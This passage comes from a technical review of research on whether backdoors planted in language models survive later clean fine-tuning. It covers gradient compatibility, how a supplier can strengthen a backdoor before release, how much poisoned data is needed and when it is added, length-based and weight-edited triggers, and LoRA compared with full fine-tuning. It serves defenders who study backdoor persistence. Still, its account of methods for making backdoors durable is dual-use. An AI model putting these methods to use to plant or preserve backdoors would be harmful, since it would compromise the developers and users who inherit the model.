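Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of such formulas on ordinary facts. They taught language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters a set of facts, trained them on other facts, and tracked how strongly each model still preferred the right answers to the first set. A first-order model closely predicted the effects of small weight changes, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data. In the smallest model, the weight change needed to forget a fact was about 18 times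 the largest change on which they had checked the first-order model.

Su and Zhang also found that the response to a small change stayed proportional over runs of 40 steps with plain gradient descent, but stopped being proportional after about ten steps with Adam. The developer in the backdoor experiment trained for 3,000 steps with an optimiser from the Adam family. Su and Zhang tested facts rather than backdoors, but it would be surprising if a formula that fails for facts within a short run described a backdoor over a much longer one.

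Finally, ASR doesn't change in proportion to the loss. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it produces the full command as long as each of the command's tokens remains the most probable at its position. A backdoor can therefore weaken for many training steps while its ASR stays at 100%, then fail on many prompts within a few more steps.

### Experiments that varied the two factors

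Since the formula can't predict how much of a backdoor survives, Zhan and colleagues tested whether strength and compatibility at least correlate with survival. They made variants of one backdoored model that differed in these two quantities, gave each variant the same clean fine-tuning at least twice, and averaged the results. They then compared variants that differed in one quantity while the other stayed within a narrow range.

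One comparison varied strength among variants whose compatibility was between −0.009 and 0.008. The weakest ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. A second comparison varied compatibility within two groups of variants, one with strength between 12.8 and 13.0 and the other between 14.5 and 14.8. In both groups ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

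The strength comparison also shows that the inner product explains only part of the fading. With compatibility near zero, the formula predicts that clean training will hardly affect the backdoor at first. Even the weakest variant in the family gave the target behaviour a probability of about 90% before clean fine-tuning, so an ASR of 23% afterwards is a large drop. Curvature, or gradients that changed during the run, must account for much of it.

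These comparisons have some weaknesses as evidence about cause. Both quantities depend on the same weights, so Zhan and colleagues could hold one only roughly steady, and the variants may have differed in other ways. They also computed compatibility from the same data that the developer then trained on, which makes it a better predictor than an outsider could obtain. The variants came from the earlier version of the experiment, which had overlapping tasks. Ordinary backdoors survived better in that version, so 23% and 95% may be too high for a developer whose data is new to the attacker.

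### A supplier can strengthen a backdoor before release

The two factors also matter because a supplier who controls the model can change them. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further before release to raise both factors, using recorded attempts at other bugs as a stand-in for the developer's data. The developer then carried out the same clean fine-tuning as before.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
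|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 3B, strengthened | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7B, ordinary | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 7B, strengthened | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30B, ordinary | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |
| 30B, strengthened | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

With 100 test prompts, the 95% range for the strengthened 7B model's attack success rate is about 65% to 82%, far above the range for the ordinary one. The strengthened model also kept its advantage when the trigger was at the earliest possible place in the record, with a success rate of 34% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 2% for the ordinary model. Strengthening did not make the models noticeably less capable. After clean fine-tuning, the strengthened 7B model resolved 23 of 300 real software issues and the ordinary one resolved 20.

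The two factors may rank versions of the same model by how well the backdoor survives, but they don't predict survival from one model to another. The strengthened 30B model had the highest strength and compatibility in the table, yet it kept only half as much of its backdoor as the 7B model. Most defenders can't compute either factor, because doing so requires knowing the trigger and the target behaviour.

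The comparison models in the same experiment support the view that both factors are needed. One version of the 7B model had a slightly positive compatibility (+0.006) but a strength of only 5.5, and clean fine-tuning reduced its ASR to 5%. Two versions with negative compatibility had strengths of 9.3 and 11.7, but their ASR fell to 0% within the first pass through the clean data. Both also produced the target command on most clean inputs (99% and 87%), which complicates the comparison because clean examples directly contradict a backdoor that fires without its trigger.

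That kind of leakage can help a defender detect the backdoor. Before clean fine-tuning, the strengthened 7B model produced the target command on about 5% of clean inputs. At that rate, 100 ordinary test prompts would have about a 99% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), though the tester would have to recognise the command as malicious. By the reinforcement learning stage, tests no longer found false triggers, but most triggered inputs still set off the backdoor. Clean training apparently removed the false triggers faster than the backdoor itself, so a developer should test an inherited model both before and after training it further.

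All of these models are far smaller than the Kimi model that Cursor started from, and the effect of strengthening at that size is unknown.

### Gradient agreement in smaller models

Cui and colleagues reached a similar view of compatibility by varying the trigger while planting the backdoor the same way. They chose a trigger for which the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient pointed in more similar directions. They measured similarity as a cosine, the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). They took the gradients at the model's final-layer representation of the text instead of at its weights, so their values are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues.

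In the 0.5B model, the ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell to 70% after the clean sentiment training. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. Two triggers in one model can't establish a general relationship, and the triggers may have differed in other ways that matter. The ordinary trigger's result also fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that small clean steps strengthen a backdoor when the similarity is positive. The trigger instead lost almost a third of its ASR.

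A third kind of trigger in the same study helps to separate strength from agreement. Cui and colleagues chose it only to lower the backdoor loss, without regard to the clean gradient. Like the gradient-matched trigger, it had an ASR of 100% in all three models at release, but much of that disappeared in later training:

| Trigger and stage | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for low backdoor loss, after sentiment examples | 91% | 4% | 77% |
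| Chosen for low backdoor loss, after maths and programming | 15% | 17% | 29% |
| Chosen for gradient agreement, after sentiment examples | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen for gradient agreement, after maths and programming | 99% | 100% | 100% |

This is better evidence than the two similarity scores, because it covers three models and a second optimised trigger. It still doesn't prove that agreement was the cause, because Cui and colleagues give similarity scores only for the ordinary and gradient-matched triggers, and backdoors with an ASR of 100% could differ greatly in strength.

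They also derived a bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning, which adds the curvature that the first-order formula omits:

new loss ≤ old loss + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG × similarity

Δ is how far the weights move, G is a limit on the size of the gradients, and β and υ are constants of the model, where β describes how sharply the gradients can change. If the weights move twice as far, the protective last term doubles but the harmful middle term quadruples. Even perfect agreement between the two gradients can therefore protect a backdoor through modest training but not through extensive training.

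Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfect agreement the loss would not rise, but their bound supports this only when Δ is small enough. The derivation also overstates the protection by using G, the largest possible gradient, instead of the actual backdoor gradient. The overstatement is especially large for a well-learned backdoor, whose gradient is close to zero. The formula is more useful as a rough description of two competing effects than as a guarantee.

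Zhan and colleagues tried Cui and colleagues' approach on their own coding agent, in the experiment with overlapping data. After clean fine-tuning, the gradient-matched trigger had an ASR of 52% and their ordinary trigger 40%, a difference that chance could explain with 100 prompts each. Strengthening the model before release gave 80%, and combining the two methods gave 100%. Cui and colleagues saw perfect persistence in small sentiment classifiers, but the choice of trigger alone didn't reproduce it in this larger agent.

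### An earlier theory of forgetting

The first-order account begins with a single training step, whereas an earlier theory considered where training ends up. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers whose owners regularly update them with new data, and proved that under certain conditions enough clean fine-tuning always removes a backdoor.

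The main condition is that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and some upward curvature in every direction. Clean training in such a bowl leads to the same model wherever it starts, and a model trained only on clean data has no backdoor. Li and colleagues also bounded how long this takes. The number of steps needed to get within a distance ε of the clean model is:

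αγ ÷ [ε(αp + (1 − α)q)]

Here α is the poisoned share of the original training data, γ is the largest curvature of the loss on poisoned examples, and p and q are the smallest curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses. If p and q are equal, the number of clean steps needed to undo the poisoning is proportional to α, so a poisoned share five times as large would take five times as many steps.

The theorem doesn't carry over to language models, because their losses aren't bowl-shaped. Many different sets of weights fit the clean data equally well, and some of them include a backdoor. The same is true of the toy model. Its clean loss doesn't depend on the trigger weight, so clean training never pulls that weight back to zero. The backdoor in that model fades because a different weight moves, which isn't guaranteed to happen in general.

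Li and colleagues then tested image classifiers, whose losses aren't convex either. They planted three kinds of backdoor in networks that recognise handwritten digits or small photographs, then updated the networks repeatedly on clean images, rotated or recoloured a little more each time. They counted the updates each backdoor lasted before its ASR fell below 50%. All three faded gradually, and faster when the images changed more between updates. That agrees with the larger effect of new data in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, although the theorem covers only clean data from the original distribution.

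The theory also implies that a larger learning rate, within limits, should remove a backdoor faster. Only the classifier experiments provide evidence for this. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the survival of all three backdoors to zero updates. Training for more passes could achieve the same result, but it took more computation and was unstable. The high rate also reduced accuracy on the photographs from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raised the rate to a high peak and then lowered it avoided most of this loss, removing the backdoors within a single update in most cases and leaving accuracy at 91%. Zhan and colleagues did not try such a schedule on their language models.

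The experiments contradicted the theory on the amount of poison. Backdoors lasted longer as the poisoned share of the training data rose from a low level, but beyond a certain share they faded sooner, and at the highest shares they didn't survive even one update. Li and colleagues suggest that the relation between poisoning and forgetting is more complicated in deep networks than in their convex model.

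## How the planting affects what survives

Li and colleagues found no simple relation between the amount of poison in an image classifier's training data and how long the backdoor lasted. Experiments on language models haven't shown one either. An attacker also chooses when the poison appears in training, what serves as the trigger, whether to use training data at all, and which model to start from. Researchers know much more about how these choices affect planting than survival. ASR at release measures only how well the planting worked.

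### How little poison planting takes

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

This result is about planting backdoors, but it also gives some evidence about how quickly they fade. The poisoned documents were scattered at random, so the 13B model read about a billion tokens of clean text between one and the next, compared with about 48 million for the 600M model. If clean pretraining quickly erased what each document taught, the longer gaps should have made the larger model harder to backdoor, and they didn't. This evidence is weak because larger models also learn more from each example, which could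 hide faster forgetting.

### The mix and timing of the poison

Souly and colleagues studied fading directly in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout their training. They planted the language-switch backdoor by resuming the pretraining of a half-trained 6.9B model on a mixture of clean and poisoned batches. They varied the share of poisoned text in a poisoned batch and how often such batches came up. Once ASR reached about 100%, they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps.

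Souly and colleagues followed three mixtures in this way. All three backdoors faded slowly, but at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, so early and late tests would have ranked them differently. Souly and colleagues do not draw a general rule from three cases, but the experiment confirms that backdoors with the same ASR at release can fade differently, as the measurements of backdoor strength suggested.

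Backdoors were about equally easy to plant at each stage of pretraining tested. Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's training from checkpoints about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through, and about four fully poisoned batches produced a strong backdoor each time. They tested survival only from the last checkpoint, where they added five poisoned batches and then ran the roughly 1,000 clean steps left in the original schedule. ASR fell by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps, much as the score does in the two-weight toy model. But this run was short and used the lowest learning rate in Pythia's schedule, so we can't tell from it how well the backdoor would survive longer training or a higher learning rate.

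The clean training steps also made the backdoor more precise. Just after planting, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger. Its accuracy on these phrases soon recovered to almost 100%, while the attack success rate was still falling slowly. Such false triggers can reveal a backdoor, which is another reason to test an inherited model before training it further.

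Souly and colleagues also varied the order of the fine-tuning data, using an 8B Llama model from Meta and the backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. In one arrangement, all the poisoned examples came before the ordinary instructions, as they would if someone inherited a backdoored model and fine-tuned it on clean data. By 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

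With 32 examples per update, that is about 3,100 updates, although a caption in the paper gives 32,000 steps. The learning rate was 0.00005. Zhan and colleagues simulated a developer who used the same learning rate and 3,000 updates, yet 7% to 20% of attacks succeeded. The planting differed much more than the clean training. A hundred poisoned examples and the hundred accompanying refusals fill only about six updates, while Zhan and colleagues' attacker trained for more than a hundred times as many. Longer planting may have produced a stronger backdoor, but the models, target behaviours and clean data also differed, so this comparison can only suggest a cause.

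When the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, 100 of them planted a strong backdoor but 20 did not. Yet 20 at the start left some of the backdoor in place even after the clean examples that followed. Earlier clean fine-tuning apparently makes a backdoor harder to plant, and shortening the clean stage reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. For a developer, it means that clean training before an attack doesn't offer the same protection as clean training after it.

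The learning rate also strongly affects planting. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. When they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90. In the Llama model, poison at the end of training was ineffective if the learning rate had declined towards zero by then. A backdoor planted at a lower rate might also be weaker and fade sooner, but Souly and colleagues did not test this by giving backdoors planted at different rates the same clean training afterwards.

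### The stage of training and the target behaviour

An attacker can also choose between poisoning pretraining and poisoning fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues simulated corrective training on models backdoored in each way. They treated answering in German as the bad behaviour and trained the models on German questions with English answers. These examples contain no trigger but teach the opposite of the target behaviour, so this training is closer to safety fine-tuning than to clean fine-tuning.

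In the Pythia model, which was backdoored during pretraining, 2,000 corrective examples brought the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 general instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was backdoored during fine-tuning, about 100 examples brought the rate below 30%, though not to zero. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, which would confine the backdoor to a small part of the model. The two tests used different models and different amounts of correction, so they don't show whether pretraining or fine-tuning leaves the more durable backdoor.

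A backdoor's target behaviour may matter more than the training stage at which it is planted. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) also poisoned pretraining, in models with at most 7 billion parameters. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, backdoors that produce gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and later training on human preferences, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. A likely reason is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the second kind of backdoor, but includes little that opposes gibberish.

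### Triggers that ordinary text contains

The persistence results so far come mostly from triggers that are fixed strings of text, but attackers can use many other kinds. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare tokens, inserted sentences, changed characters, writing style, sentence structure and logical conditions. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning backdoored models, adds triggers based on the topic or meaning of a prompt, and combinations that work only when several triggers are present. In the experiments of *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), any single word, common or rare, could serve as the trigger.

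These options differ in how often the trigger will appear in a developer's own data. Clean data is supposed to contain no triggers, and if the trigger is a rare phrase, it almost certainly doesn't. If the trigger is a common word, many ordinary examples will include it, followed by a normal answer. Each of these examples directly contradicts the backdoor, so a backdoor with a common trigger would probably fade faster than one with a rare trigger.

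Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, studied backdoors that respond to events later than the model's training data. Fine-tuning on old documents never exposes the model to such events, while fine-tuning on recent ones does so constantly. The date of the clean data could therefore matter as much as its quantity. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues used a trigger of this kind, so their persistence figures are weak evidence about how well these backdoors survive.

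Input length is an extreme case of a trigger, because every text has a length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input's token count reached a threshold, fell within a range, or matched an exact value. With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 91%. With more, it was close to 100% in models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

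In their only test of survival, they used programming tasks to plant a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it, when the input is long enough. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, a task unrelated to system prompts. The attack success rate had been close to 100% on inputs a few tokens above the length threshold, and it fell to about 40%. The model sorted articles about as well as one that had never been backdoored (91.55% accuracy compared with 91.68%), so its accuracy on the new task did not reveal the backdoor.

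The news articles probably included some long enough to trigger the backdoor, since the threshold in Wen and colleagues' main test of this attack was 64 tokens and their other experiments drew articles of 95 tokens or more from the same collection. If so, the developer's data contained the trigger together with correct behaviour, and the backdoor still worked 40% of the time. That would be more worrying than a backdoor surviving training on data without the trigger. Wen and colleagues did not run the same test with a word trigger, so this experiment does not show whether backdoors triggered by length survive better or worse than those triggered by a word.

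Another of their experiments measured the effect of such contradictions during planting. They added clean examples that met the length condition but had correct answers:

| Trigger | ASR with 20 contradicting examples | ASR with 100 contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| One exact length | 97% | 78% |
| A range of lengths | 98% | 87% |
| Any length above a threshold | 98% | 95% |

The backdoor with the narrowest trigger weakened most. Wen and colleagues suggest that a broad condition lets the model combine evidence from many lengths and treat the contradicting examples as exceptions. A simpler reason may also be that 100 contradicting examples at one exact length are much denser than 100 spread over every length above a threshold. Because the clean and poisoned examples were mixed together, the experiment measures how well a backdoor resists contradiction while it is being planted, not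 how well it persists afterwards.

Wen and colleagues' study of the mechanism suggests how a length backdoor might fade. They trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the model's internal state at each layer. In a model fine-tuned without poisoned data, the classifier became less accurate towards the last layers, because length was no longer useful once the answer was determined. In the backdoored model, it separated the two groups perfectly at every layer. Planting the backdoor had preserved length information that the model would normally discard. Later training on a task that doesn't depend on length might weaken that information again, but this is untested because they did not repeat the measurement after the news training.

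### Backdoors written directly into the weights

An attacker who controls the weights can do without poisoned training data. Cui and colleagues included one such method, BadEdit, in their comparison. It treats the backdoor as a fact to insert into the model's memory and changes selected weights directly, using only 15 example prompts. They then gave the edited models the same clean training as the others:

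| BadEdit backdoor | Qwen 0.5B | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at release | 69% | 49% | 53% |
| ASR after sentiment examples | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| ASR after maths and programming | 51% | 55% | 52% |
| Sentiment accuracy at release | 70% | 88% | 90% |
| Sentiment accuracy after sentiment examples | 90% | 90% | 93% |

After the last stage, persistence was nearly perfect in the two larger models, but the 0.5B model kept only 74% of its starting rate, although Cui and colleagues describe persistence as nearly perfect across all models. They also cap their ratios at 100%, so the 1B model's rise from 49% to 55% doesn't show.

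The simplest reading is that editing produces a weak but durable backdoor. *Lethe* describes such an edit as a hidden shortcut between the trigger and the response. Clean inputs never use that shortcut, so clean training plausibly does little to change it, just as it never changes the trigger weight in the toy model.

The BadEdit figures are also consistent with there being almost no backdoor. For the backdoors planted with poisoned data, the target behaviour was a stock refusal, which a clean model would almost never give to a sentiment question. For BadEdit, Cui and colleagues followed the method's original set-up instead. If the target there was one of the two sentiment labels, a model without a backdoor would produce it on about half of a balanced test set, so rates between 48% and 55% would be expected by chance. The 0.5B model's results fit this explanation too. Leaning towards the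 target label would raise its ASR and lower its accuracy, and both returned to ordinary levels after clean training.

The BadEdit rows are weak evidence that direct editing makes backdoors last, because Cui and colleagues don't report a false trigger rate for the edited models. A real backdoor should fire much more often with the trigger than without it, and the false trigger rate would show whether the edited models have one.

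*Lethe* also describes a method that poisons a model's first few layers to make the backdoor harder for ordinary fine-tuning to remove. Whether the backdoor survives depends on which layers the developer's training changes as well as which ones the attacker poisoned.

### Model size

Hubinger and colleagues concluded from their 2024 sleeper agent experiments that backdoors are more likely to persist in larger models, but later experiments show no steady trend with model size. If larger models generally retain backdoors more often, results from small research models understate the danger in the models that companies deploy.

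Zhan and colleagues tested three sizes with the same clean fine-tuning, and the ranking depended on where they put the trigger:

| ASR after clean fine-tuning | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, trigger at a random place | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Ordinary backdoor, trigger at the earliest place | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Strengthened backdoor, trigger at a random place | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| Strengthened backdoor, trigger at the earliest place | 1% | 34% | 34% |

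When the trigger was at a random place, the 7B model kept the most of its backdoor, and the ordinary backdoor survived no better in the 30B model than in the 3B model. With the earliest placement, survival of the ordinary backdoor rose with model size, but only from 0 to 6 successes in 100 prompts, and the uncertainty ranges for those two rates overlap (up to about 4%, and about 3% to 12%). The order of the two smaller models also reversed in the earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's tasks overlapped.

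The 30B model is also a poor test of the effect of size. It belongs to a newer generation of Qwen models and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. Planting the backdoor damaged its ability to fix software issues far more than it damaged that ability in the smaller models. Zhan and colleagues also tuned the strengthening separately for each size.

Among the smaller models that Cui and colleagues tested, the trend with size depended on how the attacker planted the backdoor. After the clean sentiment training, the larger of these models kept less of the backdoors planted with ordinary or low-loss triggers and more of the edited ones, if those were backdoors at all. The models also differed in ways other than size. Cui and colleagues used triggers of different lengths in the three models, one model comes from another family, and the ordinary backdoor started at 100% in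 the smallest model but only 46% in the largest.

The effect of model size is clearer for planting a backdoor than for its survival. The number of documents needed to poison pretraining stayed almost constant from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues planted their length backdoor equally well at all four sizes they tried. Neither study compared how long the backdoors lasted at each size. A proper test would plant backdoors of equal strength in several sizes of one model family, then give them all the same clean training. Without such a test, a developer who inherits a trillion-parameter model can't tell from its size whether a backdoor would survive fine-tuning, but should assume that planting one would take no more poisoned documents than in a small model.

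## Full updates, low-rank adapters and frozen layers

Changing every weight of a very large model takes more memory and computing power than many developers have, so they often train only a small set of weights. The method they choose determines which inherited weights clean training can change, and therefore how it can affect an inherited backdoor. Full fine-tuning can change any weight the backdoor depends on. LoRA leaves all the inherited weights unchanged, while layer freezing allows changes only in the layers that the developer leaves trainable.

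### How LoRA changes a layer

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers, which represents a piece of text, into another. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with:

W′ = W + sBA

If W has d rows and d columns, then A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The developer chooses the rank, r, to be much smaller than d, and s is a scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, which together are called the adapter. They have 2dr weights, compared with d² in W.

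For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the count is:

- original matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- adapter: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the matrix

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapter can shift every entry of the matrix, but not independently. A condenses the layer's 4,096 input numbers into 16, and B builds a correction from them. If the trigger changes the input in a way that doesn't affect those 16 numbers, the correction is the same with and without the trigger, while W responds to the trigger as strongly as before. The adapter can then weaken the backdoor only through a general correction that also applies to clean inputs.

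In the two-weight toy model, full fine-tuning moved the shared weight from −4 to −8, which cut the rate of German answers to triggered prompts from 98% to 50%. An adapter could have the same effect by leaving the weight at −4 and adding −4 of its own. The two models would behave identically, but removing the adapter would return the rate to 98%.

Developers can use one base model for several tasks by swapping adapters, but whatever an adapter does to counteract a backdoor is lost when another replaces it. A developer can also merge an adapter permanently by adding sBA to W. Merging prevents accidental removal but doesn't weaken the backdoor any further, because the merged model computes the same function as the base model with the adapter attached.

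### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

In direct comparisons, LoRA has usually left more of the backdoor in place than full fine-tuning. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested text classifiers built on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. At release, each backdoored model gave a fixed target label to more than 95% of triggered inputs. In the main test, the attacker didn't have the developer's data and used a similar dataset. The developer then trained on clean sentences from film reviews, using either full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA.

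| Model | Trigger | ASR after full fine-tuning | ASR after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 78% | 100% |
| BERT | Fixed sentence | 68% | 100% |
| BERT | Sentence structure | 68% | 79% |
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 14% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Fixed sentence | 9% | 87% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence structure | 58% | 71% |
| LLaMA-7B | Rare word | 34% | 100% |
| LLaMA-7B | Fixed sentence | 14% | 100% |
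| LLaMA-7B | Sentence structure | 47% | 71% |

LoRA left the higher rate in all nine cases. The gap was smallest for the sentence-structure trigger, perhaps because ordinary sentences in the clean data share that structure, so both methods trained on examples that contradicted the backdoor.

The developer's data made a large difference to full fine-tuning, though not always in the same direction. In BERT, it removed more of the rare-word and fixed-sentence backdoors on product reviews than on film reviews, leaving 43% and 28%. In LLaMA-7B, its advantage over LoRA with these two triggers nearly vanished on product reviews and on sentences to be judged for grammar:

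| Developer's data | Rare word, full | Rare word, LoRA | Fixed sentence, full | Fixed sentence, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 34% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Grammar judgements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all three models and datasets, LoRA left more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning in 23 of 27 comparisons, the same amount in three and less in one. Developers who use LoRA should therefore expect an inherited backdoor to survive, though it may also survive full fine-tuning.

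The attacker's choice of data also affected whether the backdoor survived. After full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B, the fixed-sentence backdoor had an ASR of almost 100% if the attacker had planted it with the developer's own film-review dataset, and 14% if the attacker had used a different set of film reviews. Zhao and colleagues conclude that clean training is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the two datasets match. That agrees with the WebArena result, in which training on the attacker's dataset without the poison removed nothing. The grammar results fit less well. The attacker had planted those backdoors with film reviews, which are very unlike the developer's grammar examples, yet rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers still worked at least 98% of the time in every model after full fine-tuning. The clean data may have been so different that it hardly disturbed the link between trigger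 and label, but no experiment tested this.

Another possible explanation for LoRA's weakness is that it trains fewer weights. Zhao and colleagues also tested prompt-based methods, which freeze the whole model and train a few extra vectors that steer it. In RoBERTa, P-tuning v1 left an average ASR of 90% on the film reviews, while P-tuning v2, which trains more weights, left 59%.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* gives evidence against that explanation. Its ASRs for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they aren't an independent replication. The paper also tests three variants of LoRA. In BERT, with the rare-word trigger and film reviews, the variants left ASRs of 35%, 43% and 56%, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning. An update with far fewer trainable weights can therefore sometimes remove more of a backdoor. But all three variants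 left ASRs above 99% with the fixed-sentence trigger in the same model, and at least 92% with the rare-word trigger in LLaMA.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the target behaviour was only a label. No direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on a current model has surfaced. Zhan and colleagues used recent coding models but only one recipe for clean fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues changed the learning rate in their LoRA run as well, so it can't serve as a comparison. Older results may not carry over to current models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that attacks which edit weights directly had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones. That finding concerns planting a backdoor, but it is a reason to test survival on the specific model being used.

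### Why a LoRA update may be too weak

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* argues that the strength and direction of the update matter more than its low rank in explaining why backdoors are hard to remove. Its analysis covers a single frozen matrix that scores the possible labels. The margin on a triggered input is the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label, and the backdoor fails when the margin is positive.

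Strength here means the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input. Write σ_W for that of the frozen matrix and σ_BA for that of the adapter's product. For inputs of length 1, and leaving out a constant that cancels, the argument has four steps:

1. On a triggered input, the frozen matrix contributes a margin of −kσ_W, where k is between 0 and 1 and measures how hard it pushes towards the attacker's label.
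2. On the clean version of the input, the adapter contributes at least mσ_BA towards the correct label, before scaling.
3. Adding the trigger changes the adapter's contribution by at most tσ_BA, so at least (m − t)σ_BA remains.
4. After scaling by s, the total margin is at least −kσ_W + s(m − t)σ_BA.

If m is larger than t, the backdoor is certain to fail when:

s > k ÷ (m − t) × σ_W ÷ σ_BA

With invented values of k = 0.5, m = 0.4 and t = 0.15, and a frozen matrix 20 times as strong as the update, s must exceed 40. If the trigger interferes more with the adapter, raising t to 0.35, s must exceed 200. The paper's formal assumption is slightly looser than step 1 because it treats k as a lower bound on the frozen matrix's push. If the push exceeds k, the formula gives too low a threshold, so it is safe only when k is the actual push.

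The paper's measurements support the idea that LoRA updates are weak. In BERT and RoBERTa, the adapter's largest singular value was far below that of the frozen weights in every layer. The paper also tested the idea more directly on LLaMA by multiplying an ordinary trained adapter's update by larger and larger factors. ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate factors, then fell sharply. Scaling doesn't change the rank, so an update of the same low rank could suppress the backdoor once it was strong enough. At a factor of 128, however, clean accuracy also fell.

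The paper's explanation for the weak updates is less convincing. The paper attributes them to the inherited models already being good at the developer's task, which left LoRA little to learn. BERT, for example, classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any clean training. But LLaMA classified only 51% of the film reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, and LoRA raised that to about 96% while leaving the backdoor fully active.

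The paper also proposes a modified method, regularised low-rank adaptation (RoRA). During training, RoRA randomly drops some of the frozen weights' contribution, which forces the adapter to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and the directions that the frozen weights use, then scales the finished update to the strength of the frozen matrix. On the film reviews, RoRA cut the ASR of LLaMA's rare-word backdoor from 100% to 2% and kept clean accuracy at 94%. It was less effective on grammar judgements, where the fixed-sentence trigger still had an ASR of 60% in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

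RoRA is also sensitive to its settings. Dropping 5% of the frozen weights instead of 10% left LLaMA with an ASR of 54%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so they can't tell whether their settings removed the backdoor.

Experiments by Zhan and colleagues give further evidence that low-rank updates can change a backdoor. They mixed two rank-16 adapters into one backdoored model in varying proportions, and the backdoor strength of the resulting models ranged from 2.25 to 16.08. But those adapters were trained with the trigger and the target behaviour. The developer's clean data contains neither, so training an adapter on it doesn't specifically target the model's response to the trigger.

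### Keeping old skills with replay or frozen layers

Developers who train a model on a new task often want to preserve what it could already do. One way is replay, which mixes examples of the old task into the new data. Another is to freeze some of the layers. The maths and programming test in which clean sentiment examples kept an optimised backdoor active was a test of replay, and Cui and colleagues also ran it with some layers of the 1.5B model frozen:

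| Method | ASR | Sentiment accuracy | Maths accuracy | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 67% | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| Full update with replay | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46% |
| Some layers frozen | 100% | 95% | 58% | 9.8% |

The backdoor survived best where the model best retained the old task. Replay preserves the old task because any change that harms it raises the loss on the old examples, and later training steps then reverse that change. If the backdoor relies on the same weights as the old task, replay restores the weights that both depend on. The replayed examples are clean, so none of them corrects what the model does when the trigger is present. Of the gradients in later training, those from the old examples are the most compatible with the backdoor.

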